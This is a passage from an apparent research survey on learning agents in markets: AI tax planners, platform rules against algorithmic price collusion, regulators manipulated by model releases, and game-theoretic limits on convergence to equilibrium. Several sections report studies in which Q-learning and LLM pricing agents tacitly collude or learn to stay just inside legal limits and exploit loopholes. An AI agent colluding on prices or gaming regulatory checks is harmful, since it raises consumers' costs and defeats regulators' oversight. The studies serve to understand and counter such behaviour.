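Karten and colleagues report in their abstract that the planner improved on Saez's approach, but in their detailed results it was 10–35% behind. With the seven US tax brackets, welfare was 93% higher under the planner's taxes than under actual US rates, and 114% higher under the Saez-style benchmark. The benchmark had an advantage because the researchers found it by starting from the planner's own schedule and searching for improvements. The large gains over US rates are also hard to interpret because the welfare measure included a penalty for workers dissatisfied with their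 taxes, and the language model determined which workers counted as dissatisfied.

*TaxAgent* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with a language-model planner ahead of Saez's approach and two other tax systems. The two studies simulated different economies, so we can't tell from them which approach is better.

A planner that learns well can still serve only the people who choose it. In another of Karten and colleagues' experiments, workers elected the planner. In a group of three, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

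### Steering customers to cheaper sellers

Online platforms also act as regulators when they decide which sellers customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, tested two rules against Q-learning sellers, which can learn to keep prices high without an agreement. The simpler rule shows customers only the cheapest seller. This lowers prices, but customers who prefer the other product can't buy it.

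The second rule also rewards a seller for having been cheap before. A seller that wins the display keeps it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose each item costs two sellers $1.00, the margin is 50 cents, and both charge $1.90. Each serves half the customers and earns an average of 45 cents per customer in the market. If one cuts its price to $1.50, it wins all the customers, and its rival can win them back only by charging less than $1.00, which is below its cost. The first seller can then earn 50 cents per customer indefinitely. Because either seller could do this, neither can rely on the other to keep prices high.

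The researchers compared the results with a market that showed both sellers to everyone:

| | Change in price | Change in consumer welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seller only, dissimilar products | −7% | −7% |
| Cheapest seller only, similar products | −8% | +35% |
| Lasting advantage, dissimilar products | −18% | +25% |
| Lasting advantage, similar products | −15% | +75% |

The figures for the lasting advantage are the best the researchers found, and come from applying the rule to 96% or 99% of customers. When it applied to everyone, much of the benefit disappeared. A hidden seller then earned nothing across a wide range of prices, so it had little to learn from. The results also depended on how the sellers learned. With dissimilar products, the lasting advantage helped customers in 68% of the learning settings tested, while the simpler rule helped them in 13%.

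In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) conclude that the platform may have to favour some sellers over others. Under a neutral rule, the algorithms can take turns serving the customers and split the profits.

A platform may not want to use such rules, because lower prices can reduce its fees. In one case with dissimilar products, a platform that takes a share of sales would break even only if each 1% rise in consumer welfare brought in 2% more shoppers. With similar products, about 0.3% more shoppers would be enough.

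A platform's own goals can also make outcomes worse for consumers. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a platform and its sellers both learned while selling to simulated AI shopping agents. Manipulation by sellers helped consumers when the platform ranked products by quality, but severely harmed them when it ranked products by sellers' bids.

### A platform that learns its own rule

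Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, had a platform learn its rule instead of using one designed by people. The platform sets a price limit and hides any seller who charges more. Each training episode has two phases. First, two Q-learning sellers adapt to the platform's rule for 50,000 steps, and the platform gets no reward. The sellers then stop learning, and the platform's reward is consumer welfare over the next 30 steps. The sellers' learning is therefore part of the platform's environment, and the platform's reward depends on the prices they charge after adapting to its rule.

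Consumer welfare came close to its maximum because the platform showed both sellers and both charged the lowest profitable price available. When the platform instead received a reward at every step while the sellers were still learning, it did no better than Johnson and colleagues' lasting advantage.

Brero and colleagues also cite an early attempt by Abada and Lambin to have a learning regulator control algorithms in electricity markets. It lacked this two-phase design, and welfare ended up lower than under collusion. But a later revision, Abada and Lambin's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), concludes that a regulator may succeed if it intervenes suitably while the algorithms are learning.

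The platform's training took 50 million steps, or about 1,000 episodes. If real sellers changed their prices once a minute, that many steps would take 95 years. A real platform would therefore have to do most of its learning in a simulation, which could misrepresent the real market.

Brero and colleagues tested one such error by raising the sellers' costs after training. A single fixed limit failed completely, because it hid every seller that charged enough to cover the new costs. A limit that varied with the sellers' prices worked much better, as long as training had included some random prices.

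### When the regulator has to react

The platform succeeded by committing to a rule and letting the sellers adapt. If the regulator adapts to firms instead, the firms may be able to steer it, as a seller can steer a buyer whose learning is predictable. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows that a company could influence the rules by releasing an AI model that nobody ends up using.

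In one example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the fairest rules. Alice's payoff is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that score 0.990. Nobody uses the new model under these rules, but Alice's payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46.

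The researchers looked for this effect in records of 80,100 games between 13 language models, comparing outcomes with and without particular models. In many of the more than 50,000 comparisons, releasing a model helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules because of a model that nobody ended up using. This became more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining games with a regulator that valued fairness, the share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%.

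These calculations show how releases could change the rules, but no company in the data was trying to manipulate a regulator. A regulator could also refuse to change its rules after every release, but after 43–53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best available.

Sellers also have to believe a commitment, because a seller has more reason to cut its price to $1.50 if it expects to keep its new customers. Q-learning sellers don't understand announcements and respond only to profits they have experienced, so we can learn little about trust from the platform experiments. LLM sellers can read a warning, but may not take it seriously. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), telling sellers about a regulator reduced their high pricing but didn't end it. Changing their actual payoffs worked better, and adding a new competitor worked best.

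*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also cautions that rules like those of Johnson and colleagues target Q-learning. LLM sellers can differ in their models, instructions and data, and the earlier studies didn't examine these differences.

### Staying just inside the law

Even if firms believe a rule, they may obey it in ways that defeat its purpose. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated 80 Q-learning firms under a legal limit on risky conduct. Some rules were vague, while others were precise enough for software to check. The firms could stay well within the limit, stay just inside it, exploit a loophole or break the law.

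| Rules | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise, adjusted when problems appear | 40.9% | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Precise, set by a Q-learning regulator | 38.2% | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Precise, designed to prevent gaming | 38.0% | 0.177 | 0.200 |

Precise rules made it easier for firms to find the limit and stay close to it, which increased harm. The Q-learning regulator reduced harm, but changed its rules nearly 13 times as much as the regulator that made simple adjustments. The Q-learning regulator may have needed more training.

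The design meant to prevent gaming made audits less predictable and checked for signs of actual harm, even among firms formally within the limit. The harm check seems to have helped far more than the randomness. In a smaller set of runs, removing the harm check raised the harm score from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179.

Even this design only brought harm back to about the level under vague rules. Vague rules also have drawbacks, since honest firms can't be sure what is allowed. He chose the costs and harms of each kind of conduct instead of estimating them from real firms, so the simulation shows that gaming can arise this way but not how large the effect would be.

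Firms run by LLMs might find such limits by reading them. In a simulated market in *Institutional AI* (2026), a firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid about $3,000 in penalties. Its status notice listed the kinds of conduct under surveillance and showed that two more clean rounds would bring relief. A notice like this helps a firm comply, but it also shows how long the firm has to behave to get relief.

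### What a weaker regulator could do

A regulator doesn't need to know everything that firms know. The tax planner did well without seeing workers' skills, and Brero and colleagues' platform learned equally effective rules without access to the sellers' internal calculations. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test for signs of collusion that a regulator could apply to the data a pricing algorithm collects, without understanding how the algorithm works.

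Revising the rules more slowly than firms adapt can even help, as the longer tax years showed. But a regulator that waits too long may always be responding to an outdated market. If firms take four months to adjust to a rule and a new AI model changes their behaviour every two months, the regulator never sees the rule's full effect.

No published experiment appears to have systematically varied the capability of both regulator and firms. Johnson and colleagues came close on the firms' side by letting the sellers' algorithms keep track of which seller had the lasting advantage. This raised the best gain in consumer welfare with dissimilar products from 25% to 50%. The rule worked better because the sellers could see what a price cut would earn them. More capable firms may not help when their best response to a rule is to find a loophole.

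The case in which firms, customers and the regulator all learn is also largely untested. The consumers in He's work followed a fixed rule, as did the shopping agents in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*. Customers who learned might discipline firms by leaving those that overcharged or harmed them, or they might give firms another learner to exploit. A first experiment could assign a small or a large model to each of the three roles and run all eight combinations. Some runs could keep the customers' behaviour fixed to show what their learning adds.

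## What learning agents converge to

Predictions of where competition between learning agents will lead usually start with the Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Agents that keep improving their strategies should stop only at such an equilibrium, but they may never reach one.

### Circling the equilibrium

In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from its opponent if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose heads half the time.

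Suppose both agents use multiplicative weights, which is another name for the exponential-weights method. Each keeps a weight for heads and a weight for tails, and picks each in proportion to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each weight by 2 to the power of what that choice would have earned on average. The matcher starts at 50% heads and the opponent at 60%. Heads would have earned the matcher 0.2 and tails −0.2, so its weights go from 1 and 1 to 1.15 and 0.87, and it plays heads 57% of the time in the next round. The opponent would have earned 0 with either choice, so it stays at 60%. As the matcher leans further towards heads, the opponent turns to tails, the matcher follows, and so on:

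| Round | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 50% | 67% | 38% | 14% | 74% | 98% | 83% |
| Opponent plays heads | 60% | 46% | 24% | 71% | 94% | 42% | 1% |

Each agent responds to where the other has just been, so both overshoot, and every lap takes them further from the equilibrium.

The averages still approach 50%. The matcher's odds of playing heads rise when the opponent's probability of heads is above 50% and fall when it is below. If the odds return to even, the opponent's excess heads and tails must have cancelled out. The odds become more extreme over time, but slowly compared with the number of rounds, so the average imbalance shrinks. In this example, average play is within about 7 percentage points of the equilibrium after 100 rounds and within about 0.7 after 10,000.

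In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated 50,000 rounds of a variant in which the equilibrium probabilities are 66.7% and 40%. Play never settled, but the averages were 66.5% and 40.5%. Someone who checked only the averages would conclude that the agents had found the equilibrium, even though at a given time an agent might be choosing the same action in nearly every round.

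This outward drift is typical of multiplicative weights. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that, in almost any zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all the actions, players can start arbitrarily close to the equilibrium and still reach a moment when each concentrates on a single action. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports a similar result when agents learn from each other's actual random moves. Smaller adjustments slow the drift. In the limit of continuous adjustment, known as the replicator dynamic, play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, as *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games and its invariant measures* (2023) recounts.

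### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that learning can be chaotic, and so less predictable than a regular cycle, even in rock-paper-scissors. They give the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the audience may still prefer one broadcaster's version, so a tie can favour one side.

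The researchers gave 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and varied how much a tie was worth to the favoured player, with the other player losing the same amount. Both players learned by the replicator dynamic. When ties were worth nothing, play followed regular orbits. When ties were worth 0.25, three of the five starting points examined most closely led to chaos, and at 0.5, four of the five did.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. From the first starting point, with ties worth 0.25, they grew about 2.7-fold every 20 time units in the model. A forecaster who knew the players' strategies to one part in a million would lose track of them after about 280 units. A thousand times more precision would extend the forecast only to about 420. Regular and chaotic orbits also lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance which kind a given starting point would produce.

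The players' average payoffs were the same as in the Nash equilibrium, although individual results varied more. Chaos also benefited the players, since an opponent can exploit a learner whose next moves are easy to predict. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos, because in any regular pattern one learner could still improve by predicting the other.

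Learning can also fail to settle in games other than rock-paper-scissors. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) reports that learning in randomly generated two-player games reached fixed points under some conditions and cycles or chaos under others. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) found that when players have many possible actions, the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. These results suggest that adding competitors can make learning less predictable, even when it makes prices more competitive. They don't show that most real markets are chaotic, because real markets have more structure than games with random payoffs.

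### Why no simple rule always works

Better learning rules solve part of the problem. Optimistic mirror descent, for example, converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. But several results show limits on what any rule can do across all games.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, consider rules in which a player adjusts to its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not to the other players' payoffs. They call such rules uncoupled. Competing firms usually have to learn this way, because they can see a rival's prices but not its profits. In one of the paper's examples, three players each choose between two options, and each wants to differ from the next player in the ring. In equilibrium, all three mix their options equally. The proof runs as follows:

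1. Suppose a smooth uncoupled rule always led to the equilibrium.
2. Raise one of player 3's payoffs from 1 to about 1.083. In the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first option 52% of the time and the others still mix equally. The rule must keep player 1 at 52% there.
3. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed. The rule must therefore also keep it at 52% in the original game, where it ought to return to 50%.
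4. The same argument applies to each player, so none of them corrects its own small deviations. The rates at which disturbances grow or shrink then add up to zero, so they cannot all be shrinking.

The argument assumes only that players lack information, not that they are selfish or rational. Uncoupled rules can still converge in special classes of games, and they can reach correlated equilibria in general. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law": there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in how players learn.

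Knowing everyone's payoffs doesn't remove the difficulty. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-player game with three actions each, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all possible strategies is a solid shape without holes. A continuous learning rule that drew every starting point to the loop and kept it there would have to pull the solid onto the loop without tearing it, which is impossible, just as a drumskin can't be pulled onto its rim without tearing. Under any continuous rule, some play must therefore cycle, settle somewhere else or leave an equilibrium after reaching it. For some games, this is true even if "equilibrium" includes every outcome in which no player could gain more than about 0.09 by switching, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

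This theorem covers only deterministic rules without memory, and the game it relies on depends on exact numerical coincidences in the payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that games without such coincidences have a trivial solution, which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players would first have to find an equilibrium.

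Computer scientists have proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable even with two players, unless a class of problems called PPAD turns out to be easy. The proof constructs games whose equilibria encode the far end of a path through a maze. Each junction is easy to inspect and the path must end somewhere, but no known method of finding the end is always much faster than following the path. If a junction's address has 100 binary digits, there are more than 10³⁰ junctions.

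Players can't avoid this difficulty by moving straight towards an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that a computer can quickly check whether a given line through the space of strategies contains an equilibrium. If players could easily compute which direction to move in, they could easily find the equilibrium along that line, so computing the direction must be as hard as finding an equilibrium.

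Another rule might take steps that are each easy to compute but need an astronomical number of them to reach equilibrium, and the known hardness results don't rule that out. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule works for all games unless the problems in the class PPAD are easy to solve. They prove this for two families of rules, and prove a related result for rules whose progress towards equilibrium is easy to measure. They leave the general conjecture open, and show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it. Whether such a rule exists may hardly matter for markets, since a rule that took billions of years to converge would be no use for predicting prices.

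### Learners with beliefs about each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) reaches a more positive result for players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies. The players repeat a game indefinitely, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose the strategy that is best given those beliefs. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, their predictions become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A repeated game can have many equilibria, including price wars and lasting high prices, and the theorem doesn't determine which one play will approach.

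Suppose an opponent in matching pennies plays heads 60% of the time, and an agent initially assigns a probability of 1% to this strategy and 99% to a fair coin. After about 230 rounds, the agent will typically consider the two equally likely, and with more rounds it will come to favor the true strategy. If it had initially assigned the true strategy a probability of zero, no amount of evidence would have raised that probability.

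Considering more possibilities does not always satisfy the condition, which economists call absolute continuity. It requires a player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in actual play. An agent that considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, including fractions, gives zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 60%, even if the opponent's play makes that share certain. *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* (Sandroni and Werlang, 1995) explains that the condition is innocuous in finite games but much stronger in infinite ones, where it covers events that nobody could observe in finite time. This agent would still learn to predict its opponent well, so the condition is sufficient for accurate prediction but not always necessary.

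Predicting an opponent is harder when the opponent is learning too, because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. Foster and Young showed in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent sees this and may change its behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

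### Choosing the learning rule as a strategy

So far, each agent's learning rule has been fixed. But a company could switch its software if another program earned more. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, therefore require the learning rules themselves to be in equilibrium, meaning that no agent should gain by switching to another rule while the others keep theirs, whichever game they turn out to be playing.

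Their solution works when both players can see all actions and payoffs. The players first try every combination of actions, which takes nine rounds if each has three. They then compute a Nash equilibrium from the payoffs they have seen and play it. If one player departs from this plan, the other minimises that player's payoff instead of pursuing its own. The number of rounds stays manageable, though computing the equilibrium can be hard in a large game. The players' designers also have to agree in advance on how to choose between equilibria.

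The plan can fail if players don't see each other's payoffs. In this example from the paper, A's payoff comes first:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays top | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| A plays bottom | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

B does better playing left whatever A does, so A should play top, which gives A 6 and B 9. But A cannot rule out a different game, in which A's payoffs are the same but B always does better playing right. A learning rule that works in both games must play bottom against a B that prefers right. B can exploit this by pretending to prefer right, which raises its own payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers A's from 6 to 1. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that a learning equilibrium need not exist under these conditions, which are close to those of competing sellers who keep their costs private.

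People can use the same trick without changing software, by misinforming their own agents. Kolumbus and Nisan study users who each tell a no-regret agent what they want and then leave it to play. In one of their examples, rescaled here, two firms choose how much to produce at a cost of 60 per unit, and the market price is 120 minus their total output. If both report the true cost, each agent produces 20 units, the price is 80 and each firm earns 400. A firm that reports 48 instead gets an agent that produces more, and the rival's agent responds by producing less:

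| | Second firm reports 60 | Second firm reports 48 |
|---|---|---|
| First firm reports 60 | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| First firm reports 48 | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

This race is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms lie to their own software. They earn less than if both had been honest, but customers gain because the price falls to 72. The customers' gain exceeds the firms' loss, so total welfare rises from 1,600 to 1,728.

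The effect of misreporting depends on the game. In games like matching pennies, a user can gain by being the only one to misreport, but in the equilibrium between users both earn what they would have earned by telling the truth. In another of the paper's examples, both users end up better off by misreporting. Kolumbus and Nisan also report a reversal in auctions. Economists recommend the second-price auction because bidders have no reason to lie, but users gain by lying to their learning agents in that auction and prefer to tell them the truth in a first-price auction. Predicting a market's outcome may therefore require knowing what users tell their agents, as well as the market's rules and the learning algorithms.

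### Other ways to predict the outcome

If both agents have no regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In matching pennies this set contains only the Nash equilibrium, which is why the averages converged in that game. In other games the set can be very large. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two learners without regret must each average a payoff of zero, but they could tie in every round, in none, or in any fraction of rounds in between. For the broadcasters, this means that viewers could always have a choice of programme or never have one. In price competition, too, learners without regret could set either low or high prices.

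Sink equilibria describe where play moves. They are defined on a graph of every combination of the players' actions, with an arrow from one combination to another if a single player would gain by making that switch. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations in which each can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the group. If the group contains just one combination, it is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

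In a version of a game that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964, two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. If the numbers match, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If the second player's number is one higher, counting 1 as one higher than 3, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. Otherwise both get nothing. If both start at 1, the second player switches to 2, the first follows to 2, the second moves on to 3, and so on around a cycle of six combinations. Those six form the only sink equilibrium, and the players' combined payoff in it is always 3. In the Nash equilibrium, both pick at random and get nothing a third of the time, so their combined payoff averages only 2. A forecast based on the Nash equilibrium would therefore understate their combined gain by a third.

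*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) explains that a computer can find all sink equilibria in little more time than it takes to read the payoffs. Earlier work had proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic, meaning a smallest set of strategies that draws in all nearby play, contains at least one sink equilibrium. The paper disproves the hoped-for one-to-one match between sink equilibria and attractors. Its counterexamples include a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor. The arrows used to define sink equilibria each represent one player switching completely from one action to another, so they leave out some routes that real learners can take by shifting their probabilities gradually and at the same time.

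The paper also gives a condition under which sink equilibria do identify the attractors of a two-player game exactly, and this condition can be checked on small parts of the game. Even when it holds, sink equilibria don't show how long play stays at each combination. They can also be too broad to be useful. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only sink equilibrium contains all nine combinations. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten sellers and 21 possible prices for each, there are about 17 trillion.

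Empirical game analysis simplifies the problem by treating each complete agent as a single strategy. Researchers run every pairing of a few agents in a simulator, record the average payoffs in a table and analyse the table as a small game. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove that, with enough runs, the equilibria of the estimated game are approximate equilibria of the simulated game, and vice versa.

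The number of runs needed can be large. Suppose five agents compete in all 25 pairings of two roles, with payoffs between 0 and 1. A standard statistical bound requires about 1,520 runs of each pairing, or 38,000 in total, for a 95% chance that every average payoff is within 0.05 of its true value. Many of the experiments with LLM agents in simulated markets used ten runs or fewer per setting. Fewer runs may be enough when results vary little, but the pricing experiments showed that results can vary widely.

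*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) lists a simulator that misrepresents the market among the main sources of error, and more runs can't correct it. An empirical game also covers only the agents that researchers included, so adding another agent can overturn its conclusions. But the methods can complement each other. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite earlier work that used sink equilibria to rank game-playing algorithms without assuming that their owners will reach a Nash equilibrium.

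### Agents without a fixed update rule

Most of these theorems begin with a formula that calculates the next strategies from the current ones. No one can write down and analyse such a formula for an LLM agent. Its next move depends on its instructions, its record of earlier play, how a program has summarised that record, and chance. It may also change its approach during the game. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) raised the same difficulty about people, who probably change how they learn as a game goes on.

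Some of the impossibility results don't apply directly to LLM agents. Milionis and colleagues exclude randomness and memory, and an LLM agent usually has both. An agent that works out what its rivals want is also not uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. Convergence still isn't guaranteed, because the agent may guess its rivals' payoffs wrongly, and Foster and Young's feedback loop gets stronger when each side reasons about the other's reasoning.

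LLM agents also lack the guarantees of simpler learners. Nobody has proved that an off-the-shelf language model has low regret, so even its average play need not approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. A researcher can measure its regret from a record of play, but the model may behave differently with a new prompt or after a version change. In the pricing experiments, summarising the history and hiding the rival's prices moved the same model from near-monopoly prices most of the way to competitive ones.

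Empirical games are probably the most practical option for such agents, because they require only the agents' results. But each combination of model, instructions and memory counts as a separate strategy. Three models with four sets of instructions and two kinds of memory make 24 agents and 576 pairings in a two-role game. Adding a fourth model raises the total to 1,024, and a developer may release one before the first runs are finished.
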